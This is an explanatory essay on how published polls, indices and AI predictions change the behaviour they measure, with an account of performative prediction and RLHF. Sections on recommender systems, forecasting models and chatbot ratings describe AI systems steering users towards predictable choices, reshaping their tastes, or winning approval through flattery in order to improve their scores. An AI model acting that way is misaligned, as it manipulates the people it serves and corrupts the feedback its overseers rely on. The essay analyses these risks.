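# Reflexivity in opinion polls and markets, and what it implies for AI systems that learn human values

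## When a measurement reaches the people it measures

Reflexivity is a two-way link in which beliefs about people, or measurements of them, change the behaviour they describe. A published opinion poll can affect opinion because voters read polls, and a stock index can affect the prices of the shares it lists because some investors buy whatever the index contains. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem fatal to economic forecasting. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the activity it forecast (recounted in *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). Many of the effects researchers have since measured are small, and some run opposite to what people expected. Reflexivity now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI systems on their users' ratings, clicks and stated wishes.

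### A party that rose in the polls, and a poll of nobody

In mid-September 2025, six weeks before a Dutch general election, a poll by Ipsos I&O (2025) put the centrist party D66 at 8.5 percent, less than half the share of the leading party. On 17 October NL Times covered the party's rise in *D66 rising in the polls as safe choice for dissatisfied voters* (2025), reporting that D66 had reached 13 to 17 seats in a weighted average of polls and now stood just above the VVD, a larger liberal party. About half of voters had not yet picked a party. People who read that report could then be surveyed in the next poll. An Ipsos I&O poll of 23–24 October had D66 at 14.4 percent, and the company's final poll, from 25 to 28 October, put it first with 15.4 percent, ahead of the far-right PVV. On 29 October D66 won with 16.9 percent of the vote, a result that Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political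 foundation, examined in *The 2025 Dutch elections*.

Some evidence suggests that the polls helped D66. NKO's *Veelstemmig*, the report of the Dutch national election study, describes wide attention to polls during the campaign, and 40 percent of voters settled on a party only in the last few days or on election day. A summary of that study, the University of Amsterdam's *Belangrijkste bevindingen rapport Veelstemmig* (2026), attributes D66's first place partly to an outsized share of these late deciders. According to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, as D66 surged in the polls, it looked increasingly likely to enter government, which gave tactical voters a reason to choose it.

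But the same analysis lists other causes for D66's rise. The party's leader, Rob Jetten, began a winning streak on a popular television quiz on 11 September. Far-right activists attacked the party's headquarters on 20 September, and on 12 October Jetten got an unexpected place in a televised debate after the PVV's leader withdrew. Any of these could have raised D66's support, and therefore its poll numbers, even if no voter had read a poll. The last increase, from 14.4 to 15.4 percent, is also small enough to be sampling error. We can't tell from this record how much of the rise the polls themselves caused.

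A fabricated poll comes closer to isolating the effect of publication, because its numbers do not measure anyone's opinion. In October 2026 an American firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented nearly all its data, after the polling website FiftyPlusOne confronted it (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026, *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*). Several well-known polling averages had included its figures. In late June, a Wedgewood poll had shown Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan politician, falling into single digits. She says in *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) that fundraising then "dried up" and reporters began to call about her leaving the race. By 5 July she had suspended her campaign for the US Senate, according to ABC News' *Democrat Mallory McMorrow suspends her Michigan Senate campaign* (2026). Her account does not prove that the poll caused this, because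 a campaign already in trouble would have looked much the same. But in her account donors and journalists reacted to the poll, and studies of voters can miss such effects.

### Bandwagons, underdogs and forecasts

A bandwagon effect occurs when support for an option rises because people learn that it is popular or gaining, as when an undecided voter reads that D66 is climbing and votes for it. An underdog effect occurs when support rises because people learn that the option is behind, as when a voter reads that a small party is heading for a heavy defeat and backs it out of sympathy. Marsh (1985), in *Back on the Bandwagon*, calls it a bandwagon effect when news of majority opinion leads some people to adopt the majority view "for whatever reason". This definition covers very different motives. One voter wants to be on the winning side, another takes the crowd's choice as evidence of quality,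 and a third wants to avoid wasting a vote.

Researchers also differ on what counts as popular. Marsh's definition concerns the majority view, while the Danish survey experiment *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* concerns parties that are gaining or losing. In October 2025, D66 was gaining but did not lead until the last days, so only the second definition would fit most of its campaign. The choice of definition can affect whether popularity appears to win or lose votes. In *The Bandwagon Effect*, Barnfield found that voters who saw polls with Joe Biden ahead in their state in 2020 became less likely to vote for him, whereas British voters who saw polls with Labour's share growing in 2017 became more likely to vote Labour. Schmitt-Beck's review of the field, *Bandwagon Effect* (2016), concluded that bandwagon effects are real but usually weak and dependent on particular conditions.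 Its companion entry, *Underdog Effect* (2016), rates the evidence for underdog effects as rather weak.

A forecast is self-fulfilling when publishing or using it pushes the outcome towards it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast is self-defeating when publishing or using it pushes the outcome away from it. For example, drivers who hear that a road will be clear may all take it and cause congestion.

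These terms describe where the outcome lands relative to the forecast, while "bandwagon" and "underdog" describe why people changed their behavior. A forecast can defeat itself without anyone switching to the underdog. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a candidate whose victory looks nearly certain, so some supporters stay home and the result is closer than forecast. A forecaster who knew in advance how readers would react could look for a fixed point, a figure that still matches the outcome after people have reacted to it.

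### Four things that can change

When a figure is published, it can change what people privately hold, what they say, what they do, and who takes part.

A measurement can change what people think, what they say or what they do. Most readers have the first in mind, as when someone who was indifferent to D66 comes to like it. What people say can also change while their opinions stay the same, and so can what they do. A person who believes a view is unpopular may hide it from an interviewer, or claim the opposite, while still holding it. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, around half of the 2023 vote for GL-PvdA, the Dutch alliance of the Green Left and Labour parties, came from people who chose it for strategic reasons, and many of them also found D66 acceptable. Such a voter can switch to D66 in 2025 because it now looks like the stronger challenger to the far right, without changing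 their opinion of either party.

Participation covers both voting and answering surveys. Stewart (2018) explains in *Yes, there was a "youthquake" in the 2017 snap election* that British pollsters in 2015 were too ready to assume that young people would vote, because the young people who agreed to be polled were more engaged with politics than average. A published figure can skew participation further if it makes one side's supporters keener to take part.

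We cannot tell from a total alone which of the four effects occurred. Suppose that in an electorate of 1,000 people, 400 prefer party A and 600 prefer party B. A survey reaches all of them and finds A at 40 percent. After the result is published, a second survey finds A at 44 percent. Perhaps 40 supporters of B now prefer A, or perhaps they still prefer B but tell the interviewer they prefer A. Or perhaps nobody has changed their opinion or their answer, but 91 discouraged supporters of B have declined to respond, which leaves A with 400 of 909 responses, or about 44 percent. In an election, 40 people who prefer B but vote tactically for A would also bring A to 44 percent.

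The 1948 US presidential election, in which the favourite Thomas Dewey lost to Harry Truman, is a real example of this problem. The vote count is consistent with two explanations. Dewey's supporters may have been so sure of winning that they played golf instead of voting, or Truman's gains during the campaign may have drawn in more voters. *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect how it performs at the election?* (The Conversation, 2024) presents both and expresses doubt that the polls alone kept enough Republicans at home to decide the election.

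Interviewing the same people twice shows who dropped out, and a credible promise of anonymity narrows the gap between what people say and what they believe. But neither shows whether the published figure caused a change in opinion. Support and beliefs about support also influence each other, and people tend to think their own side is more popular than it is, partly from wishful thinking. If a party's supporters expect it to win, the expectation may have produced their support, or the reverse. Rothschild and Malhotra, in *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?* (2014), conclude that observation alone cannot separate the two effects and that researchers need experiments.

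### How AI systems learn what people want

Value learning means inferring what people want or approve of from their ratings, choices or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. The best-known method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people rate highly. Standard RLHF has three steps.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect a great many such choices.
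2. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. They choose the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73 percent of the time.
3. The developers train the language model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

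The raters never see the scores, so the scores are private predictions, which cannot alter events as public predictions can. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this distinction to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. The raters do see the model's answers. In step 1 the rater reads both answers before choosing, and a persuasive one can change the rater's view of the question. After step 3 the developers release the model, millions of people talk to it, and the next round of raters comes from that public. Existing techniques leave out this influence because they represent human preferences by a single reward function that does not change, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out.

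Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, learn mostly from clicks and viewing time. The system predicts what a visitor will like, puts it at the top of the screen, and records whether the visitor clicks. The visitor therefore sees the system's output before producing each data point. Predicting that someone will like a video makes a click more likely, because the system then displays the video prominently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that such a system can predict well either by learning what people already choose or by steering them towards choices that are easier to predict. A good accuracy score could come from either. Carroll and colleagues add that people judge each recommendation by their tastes at that moment, so a system trained to maximize clicks over a long period may gain by changing those tastes.

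Companies can also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. Anyone who presses one has just read the reply, and may have been talking to the same system for months. People who never press the buttons, or who have stopped using the product, leave no ratings.

Public consultations are slower and more deliberate. A developer or public body asks a group of people which rules an AI system should follow. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the organisers turn those with broad support into principles for training. The system's output reaches people less directly here, but it can still reach them if they consult a chatbot before voting or if organisers use a language model to summarise the discussion. A platform that displays running totals is also, in effect, publishing a poll to people who are still voting.

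All these data are ambiguous in the same way as the 44 percent. Suppose a developer makes a chatbot agree with its users more often, and thumbs-ups rise. This could be because users have come to want agreement, because they are rating more politely, because they are asking questions to which agreement is a fair answer, or because the users who disliked the flattery have left. In Fybish and Susnjak's terms, a system's decisions create an individual feedback loop when they change a person's own characteristics, and a sampling feedback loop when they change which groups remain in the data. A developer who retrains on the new ratings without knowing which loop is at work may mistake the critics' departure for a change in what people value.

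### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show which outcomes are possible under which assumptions, such as when a cycle of publication and reaction settles down and when it keeps growing, but it can't show how large the effects are. The cleanest way to measure their size is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who sees the published result or the system's output. Researchers measure both the people who saw it and those who didn't, then compare the two groups. With enough participants, a difference between the groups must come from the exposure. But experiments often lack the competing news and weeks of repetition of a real campaign, and many record how people say they will vote rather than how they actually vote.

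Natural experiments recover some of that realism. They use a real event, such as a change of law, that exposes some people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Many countries ban the publication of polls in the last days before an election, so a change in such a ban could serve as a natural experiment, though it is hard to show that nothing else changed at the same time. Sturgis, Jennings and Mussav-Rizi used a related approach in *Do vote intention polls influence voters' electoral decisions*. They linked published polls to repeated interviews with the same British voters before the elections of 2015, when the polls hardly moved, and 2017, when Labour surged late. This design follows real voters through real campaigns, but voters were not randomly assigned to see particular polls, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical model accounts for everything else that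 influenced votes.

Market data provide unusually precise timing. If a share jumps on the day an index provider announces that it will add the share to its index, and comparable shares do not, the announcement is the likely cause. The price alone does not show whether buyers expected index funds to buy the share or took the announcement as good news about the company. Case histories, such as those the financier George Soros used to build a theory of booms and busts, can show the order of events and suggest a mechanism. They cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and the story of D66 has the same limitation.

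Usage records from AI systems cover enormous numbers of people acting as they normally would, and can show which outputs came before which choices. But users decide what to ask and when to leave. Someone who already holds a strong view may seek out a chatbot's agreement, and the log will then show agreement followed by a strong view, even if the chatbot had no influence. A company can avoid this problem by running an experiment that gives users different versions of a system at random.

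## Whether a published forecast can come true

Morgenstern argued against economic forecasting on the grounds that a forecaster can correct a figure for people's reaction to it, but people will then react to the corrected figure, and so on without end. Two papers from 1954 showed that a forecast can be correct despite this regress. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon studied election polls. Both papers found that if the outcome responds continuously to the published figure, at least one figure will still be right after people have reacted to it.

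### The figure that confirms itself

Suppose two parties contest an election, and 52 percent of voters privately support party A. A published lead wins A a few more votes: for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50, A gains 0.3 points. If $P$ is the published figure, the outcome is

$$R(P) = 52 + 0.3\,(P - 50).$$

If a pollster publishes the true private figure, 52 percent, A wins 52.6 percent, so the poll measures voters' private views correctly but gets the election result wrong. A forecast that is still correct after publication must equal the outcome it produces, so it must satisfy $P = 52 + 0.3(P - 50)$. The solution is about 52.86 percent.

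The 0.3 is the feedback slope, which is how many points the outcome moves when the published figure moves by one point. The slope can also be negative. If A's supporters grow complacent when they read that A is ahead, it might be −0.5. Publishing 52 then leads to an outcome of 51, and the self-confirming figure is about 51.33. In general, for a slope of $b$, the self-confirming figure, or fixed point, is $50 + 2/(1-b)$.

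The slope can be positive even if no voter likes to be on the winning side. *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (Cukierman, 1986) models an electorate in which some voters know how able the candidates are and others don't. Every candidate claims to be able, so the uninformed voters reasonably treat a good poll as evidence of ability. But a candidate may also poll well because the public has moved towards that candidate's policies. Uninformed voters can't tell the two causes apart, so they give such a candidate too much credit for ability, and the candidate wins by more than if everyone had been fully informed.

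The existence proof can be drawn as a square, with the published figure along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100. Every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right is a forecast that came true. The response curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no outcome can be below 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no outcome can be above 100. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it in retelling the argument, a pencil cannot connect those two edges without touching the diagonal, unless it leaves the square or lifts off the paper. With a slope of 0.3, the line runs from 37 on the left to 67 on the right and crosses the diagonal at 52.86. With a slope of −0.5, it runs from 77 down to 27 and crosses at 51.33.

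This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed point theorem. In higher dimensions, any continuous map of a solid region such as a disc or a triangle into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The general theorem covers elections with three or more parties, where the pollster publishes several vote shares.

*Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) quotes at length a passage in which Grunberg and Modigliani write that they have shown correct public prediction to be possible only if correct private prediction is possible. Suppose the pollster in the example knows the slope but puts private support at 53 when it is really 52. The pollster calculates a self-confirming figure of 54.29, publishes it, and A wins 53.29 percent. The published figure is off by one point, the same as the original error. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin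 of error of about three points, so the private error can easily exceed the 0.86 points that the correction adds.

### Whole votes and sudden jumps

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon could not apply Brouwer's theorem, because votes come in whole numbers and the theorem requires continuous quantities. He also thought the proof redundant, since everyone already knew that some published election forecasts come true. In *Spurious Mathematical Modelling* (1984), he complained more broadly that social scientists borrow the prestige of mathematics, hoping to repeat the success of physics. In 1998 John Barrow, of the University of Sussex, repeated the objection about whole numbers in a letter to Times Higher Education, after a reviewer, Steven Durlauf, had dismissed it as missing the point.

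The objection is correct, but it makes little practical difference. Suppose an electorate of 1,000 has a slope of −0.5, the pollster publishes to one decimal place, and halves round up to the next whole vote. Publishing 51.3 percent produces 514 votes, or 51.4 percent. Publishing 51.4 percent produces 513 votes, or 51.3 percent. No other figure matches its outcome either, so this election has no exactly self-confirming forecast. But with either of these two figures, the pollster is wrong by only one vote in a thousand. In an electorate of millions, nobody would notice the discrepancy.

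A forecaster may have no accurate forecast to publish if many voters change their behavior at the same published figure. Suppose A wins 52 percent whenever the poll shows it below 51, but only 49 percent when the poll shows 51 or more, because a comfortable lead keeps some supporters at home. Then no published figure comes close to matching the result, and the theorem's guarantee does not hold. Whether real responses jump like this depends on how voters react. If they differ in how large a lead makes them complacent, the result changes almost smoothly with the published figure, but if they all respond to one headline, it can jump.

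The charge that the theorem is redundant is also unconvincing. Past forecasts that came true may be ones that nobody reacted to, so they would not answer Morgenstern. The theorem covers the case he cared about, in which people do react.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem than the fact that votes come in whole numbers. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the question to markets whose participants face uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, Jordan found, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

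### Finding the figure

Aubert's side of the argument is stronger on a second point, which is that proving a figure exists does not provide a method of finding it. Grunberg and Modigliani had never claimed otherwise. The philosopher Roger Buck had read them as describing a series of failed forecasts, each corrected for the reaction to the last, until one matches what the public does. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misunderstood their theorem.

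Sometimes the published forecasts eventually match the result. Suppose the pollster first publishes 52, then always publishes the result that the previous figure would have produced, while private support stays the same.

| Feedback slope | First figure | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Self-confirming figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52 | 52.6 | 52.78 | 52.83 | 52.85 | 52.86 |
| −0.5 | 52 | 51 | 51.5 | 51.25 | 51.38 | 51.33 |
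| −1 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| −1.5 | 52 | 49 | 53.5 | 46.75 | 56.88 | 50.8 |

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by the slope. If the slope is between −1 and 1, the figures therefore approach the fixed point, from one side if the slope is positive and from alternating sides if it is negative. At −1 they alternate between two values forever, and at −1.5 they swing more and more widely, even though a self-confirming figure of 50.8 exists.

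A forecaster who knew the response could calculate the answer without the series. But as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, that requires knowing the whole response function, including how many people will believe the forecast. If half the expected readers ignore the poll, a slope of 0.3 becomes 0.15, and the right figure falls from 52.86 to 52.35. Getting the sign wrong is worse. If a pollster expects a slope of 0.3 and publishes 52.86, but the slope is really −0.5, A will win 50.57 percent and the forecast will be off by 2.3 points. Publishing the uncorrected 52 would have missed by only one point. So a pollster who is unsure whether to expect a bandwagon or an underdog effect may do best to make no correction.

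### Several self-confirming figures

A straight line with a gentle slope crosses the diagonal once. A steeper response can cross it several times, and a response can be steep because people react to how they expect others to react. Rochberg imagines a president announcing that the stock market will fall. Some investors sell because they believe it, others because they expect the first group to sell, and still others because they expect the second group to sell. If a share $x$ of investors at each step goes on to the next, and each step counts equally, the total effect is $x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots$, or $x/(1-x)$. This is 0.43 when $x$ is 0.3, but 9 when $x$ is 0.9. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. A group of mostly trackers can make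 almost any fully believed forecast come true.

Party A again has private support of 52 percent, and the response is now S-shaped. Near 50, each extra point in the published figure raises the outcome by two points, but the poll can never add or remove more than eight points because most voters ignore it. The outcome is 44 for published figures up to 46, rises steeply between 46 and 54, and stays at 60 from there on. The curve crosses the diagonal at 44, 48 and 60, so a published forecast of any of these figures would come true.

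A forecast of exactly 48 percent comes true, but it is unstable. If the pollster publishes 49 instead and keeps publishing each result as the next forecast, the figures rise to 50, 52, 56 and then 60, where they stay. Starting from 47, they fall to 46 and then 44, where they stay. An invented poll could therefore decide whether a party that most voters privately prefer wins with 60 percent or loses with 44, because a two-point difference in the starting figure is enough.

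In either series, the last poll showed A at 44 percent and A won 44 percent of the vote, so the pollster's record looks perfect. Yet 52 percent of voters preferred A before anyone published a poll. A published poll's accuracy is therefore not evidence of what people wanted beforehand. Only a measurement of people who had not seen the poll could provide that evidence.

The distinction matters less when the feedback is weak. With a slope of 0.3, the settled figure is less than a point from private support and the winner is the same. Schmitt-Beck concludes that bandwagon effects are usually weak, which suggests that most polls are closer to this case. But a response can be weak on average and steep in a narrow range, for instance where a small party starts to look capable of winning seats. Markets may be different, and Soros denies that they tend towards any settled point.

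### Models that change their own data

Machine learning researchers took up the problem late. The field's standard theory assumes that a model's predictions don't influence the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped that assumption. Its model makes a separate prediction about each person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whereas Simon's pollster publishes one number about everybody. Each prediction can affect the person it concerns.

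Their central device is the distribution map. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a model. The map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one case $z$, and the performative risk is the average loss on the data the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

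A model can be the best in two ways. A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With suitable numbers, their example also describes the electorate above. Half the voters lean towards A and each start with a 52 percent chance of voting for it, while the other half lean equally the other way. The model tells each voter how likely that voter is to choose A, and the feedback slope is 0.3. The score is the average squared error, counting a vote for A as 1 and any other vote as 0. Among the voters who lean towards A, the stable model correctly predicts that 52.86 percent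 will vote for A. The optimal model predicts 55 percent, but only 53.5 percent do.

The optimal model is thus wrong by 1.5 points but has a lower loss than the stable model, 0.2490 against 0.2492. Its exaggerated forecast makes the voters more one-sided, and one-sided voters are easier to predict. This is the steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish from learning. If the votes stayed as they were under the stable model, switching to 55 percent would raise the loss to 0.2496, so the switch would be a mistake if the aim were only to learn. But the votes shift, which lowers the loss by slightly more than the mistake raises it. The gain is tiny here, but it grows quickly with the slope. At a slope of 0.45, the stable prediction is 53.6 percent and the optimal one is 70 percent, which leads 61 percent to vote for A.

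The score of Simon's pollster depends only on the gap between the poll and the vote total. At a fixed point that gap is zero, so the pollster has nothing to gain by making voters more predictable. A model that must predict individuals cannot reach zero error, because two people who look identical in the data may act differently, so it can still reduce its error by changing people's behavior to be easier to predict.

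How developers train a forecasting system determines whether it approaches fixed points, which are predictions that are accurate once the world has responded to them, or learns to steer the world. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI forecaster whose predictions influence the world. Training leads towards fixed points if each step treats the world's response as fixed, because the forecaster then gets no credit for changing that response. If training does give credit for such changes, it rewards steering.

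### When retraining settles down

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They put a model into use, collect the data that result, fit a new model and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if three quantities stand in the right relation:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
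- $\beta$ limits how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model.
- $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. A high value means a sharply defined best model, which a small change in the data cannot shift far.

Retraining converges whenever $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is less than 1, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most that ratio. The ratio has the same role as the size of the feedback slope in the table of polls. In the coin example, each round multiplies the distance by 0.3.

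Without the curvature condition, retraining may never converge. The condition is easy to overlook because in ordinary machine learning a flatter loss only slows training. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a straight-line loss, where the best setting is always one of two extremes. Retraining alternates between them forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. They also give a version of Simon's problem with jumps, in which the population does the opposite of whatever the model predicts and no stable model exists.

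In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than using the latest data alone. They also observe faster convergence in tests. The poll with a slope of −1 shows why older data can help. The pollster publishes 52 and gets 50, then publishes 50 and gets 52. If the pollster then publishes the average of the two results, 51, the result is also 51.

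The original theory also assumes that people respond fully to each model before the next one arrives, and that their response depends only on the current model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys versions that relax these assumptions. Drivers may adapt to a new navigation system within hours, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. In these versions, the next data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. The system settles only when people have stopped adapting and the model is the best one for the data they now produce.

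### Stable models that serve people badly

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is sharply curved and the data respond only weakly to the model, a stable model must be close to an optimal one. The limit on the distance between them shrinks in proportion to how strongly the data respond. When the data respond strongly, a stable model may be much worse than another model that nobody has tried, and its own data will not reveal this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they believe. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check stability by retraining once, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would create.

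Even the optimal model is optimal only at predicting outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If a model predicts that a patient will almost certainly die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction was accurate, so retraining the model on that death reinforces the same prediction. The hospital cannot tell from the data whether treatment would have saved the patient.

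Their example of the opposite is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Staff arrange follow-up care for those at high risk, some of them stay well, and the model looks wrong because the hospital made good use of it. If the hospital then retrains the model on these patients' data without recording who received the care, the new model may rate similar patients as low risk, and the care may stop.

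Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the most general answer so far to Morgenstern, showing that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. Accuracy here means that outcomes simulated from the predictions pass the same statistical tests as the real ones. Simon's requirement was stricter, because a single published figure had to match the outcome. A sudden jump in how people respond to the forecast can make that impossible. But Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions in the statistical sense are often undesirable, and concludes that accuracy was too limited a goal.

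How much of this applies to a particular system depends on its distribution map, and nobody has measured a complete one. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Collecting one would mean deploying many models, including bad ones, which could be expensive or unethical. Researchers instead use made-up data, or real records with reactions calculated from a formula. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records and simulated how applicants would adjust their finances to look more creditworthy.

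## Randomised experiments with polls and popularity counts

Reactions to polls are easier to measure than reactions to deployed models, because researchers can show different people different figures and compare what they say next. Rothschild and Malhotra did this with 234 Americans in an online survey in the winter of 2011–12. Participants first gave the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would vote for each of three policies in a national referendum: fewer troops in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, they read what percentage of Americans supported each policy, a figure the researchers had picked at random between 20 and 80. Participants then gave their probabilities again.

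Raising the published figure from 20 to 80 percent raised participants' own support by about 8 points, a feedback slope of about 0.14. If a whole electorate reacted this way, a party with 52 percent private support would have a self-confirming forecast of 52.3 percent. The sample was small, though, and the margin of error for the slope runs from about 0.06 to 0.21.

The average combines very different shifts for people with weak and strong views. Rothschild and Malhotra estimate that people who began at exactly 50 moved by about 19 points over the full range of figures, while people who began at 0 or 100 did not move at all. The estimated shift also varied by issue. It was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing, but these differences could be chance, because each estimate has a standard error of more than four points. Only the free trade result was clearly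 different from zero. If the differences are real, a plausible explanation, suggested by Rothschild and Malhotra, is that free trade cut across party lines and people had little idea how popular it was.

### The number and the story around it

Polls in a real campaign don't range from 20 to 80 percent. In *Off the fence, onto the bandwagon?*, Van der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering (2016) showed Dutch voters real poll results from the preceding weeks, in a survey experiment with 23,421 participants. Plain results had no effect on how people said they would vote. Emphasising a party's growth did raise its support, though the researchers call the effect subtle.

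The lack of response to plain results need not contradict the American experiment. With a slope of 0.14, a party that rises three points in the polls would gain only 0.4 points from publication, which even a survey this large could miss. The two studies are harder to reconcile on who reacts. The Dutch researchers found no evidence of a stronger effect among undecided voters, whereas in the American experiment people with weak views moved most. Perhaps undecided voters know the parties well and are hesitating between two of them, while many people have barely thought about free trade agreements.

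In *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017) describe a Danish experiment that presented polls in news articles. In January 2014 they randomly divided 3,011 members of an internet panel into five groups. Four groups each read a different invented newspaper article, which stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds, and the fifth read nothing. The articles reported that the Social Democrats, then at around 21 percent, had gained or lost five points, or that the Conservatives, then at around 4 percent, had gained or lost two. Each article included a graph and comments from a professor of political science.

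For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to say they would vote for the party than people who read about a loss. Comparisons with the group that read nothing gave weaker results. When the two parties were pooled, good news raised support by a statistically significant amount, but bad news did not significantly lower it. An earlier report of the same experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, concluded that the effect is strongest for rising parties, but the difference in size between the two reactions could easily be due to chance. Dahlgaard and colleagues found no differences by age, gender, education or previous vote. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the article. Given the Dutch result, the article may have caused most of the effect.

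Reports that a party is gaining support may influence people by changing what they expect. *Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations* (Barnfield, 2023) reports six survey experiments in Britain with more than 14,000 participants in total. Participants thought a party was more likely to win if it had just risen to its current share than if it had the same share without evidence of a rise. This held even when the rise was well within the polls' margin of error. A rise from 37 to 40 percent raised expectations more than two polls at 40 percent did, although the two polls at 40 are better evidence of 40 percent support.

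These experiments measured expectations, and Barnfield says there is limited evidence that polls move votes in the same direction. One of the works he cites for this, *The Power of Polls?* (Roy, Singh and Fournier, 2021), reports ten experiments with simulated election campaigns in Argentina, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers randomly assigned which participants had polls available during the campaign, then examined how much information people looked for and how they voted. This is closer to a real campaign than giving respondents an article they cannot skip, and using six countries makes the results less likely to depend on one party system.

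Most survey experiments test a single exposure and measure its effect within minutes. Rothschild and Malhotra asked for people's views again immediately after showing them the figures, and the Danish respondents said how they would vote if the election were tomorrow. Neither design can show whether the effect lasts until the next day, whether seeing more polls adds to it, or what happens when two polls disagree. The effect in a real campaign could be larger, because voters see many polls, or smaller, because they ignore most of them.

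### Elections with money at stake

Participants may take more care when their votes have consequences. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 among real, politically active organisations. When they saw polls beforehand, votes for the most popular option rose by 7 percent on average. The additional votes came from both minority options and options of middling popularity.

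A laboratory can also repeat an election many times, which gives voters a chance to learn how far to trust the polls. In *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues had 375 participants at British universities vote in groups of fifteen. After three practice rounds, each group held fifteen elections between two candidates, J and K. Voters earned more if the winner was close to their assigned political position and had a high "valence", a measure of quality from 1 to 120 that changed with each election. Seven of the fifteen voters knew both candidates' valence. The other eight had to infer it from five polls, each of four randomly chosen voters. In the biased condition, everyone saw only the two polls most favourable to K.

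| Biased polls compared with | Did voters know about the bias? | Rise in K's vote share | Elections won by K, unbiased and biased | Informed voters' choices for K against their own interest, unbiased and biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five polls | No | 16 points | 60%, 80% | 8.6%, 19.8% |
| Two polls picked at random | No | 8.6 points | 61.6%, 73.3% | 8.8%, 13.8% |
| All five polls | Yes | 6.1 points | 56.7%, 64% | 8.8%, 9.1% |

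Participants learned the result after every election, so they could have noticed that the polls kept overstating K's support. The effect showed little sign of fading as they gained experience. It also cost them money, because worse candidates sometimes won. In the first experiment, the higher-quality candidate won all 60 elections with unbiased polls but lost 12 of the 60 with biased ones.

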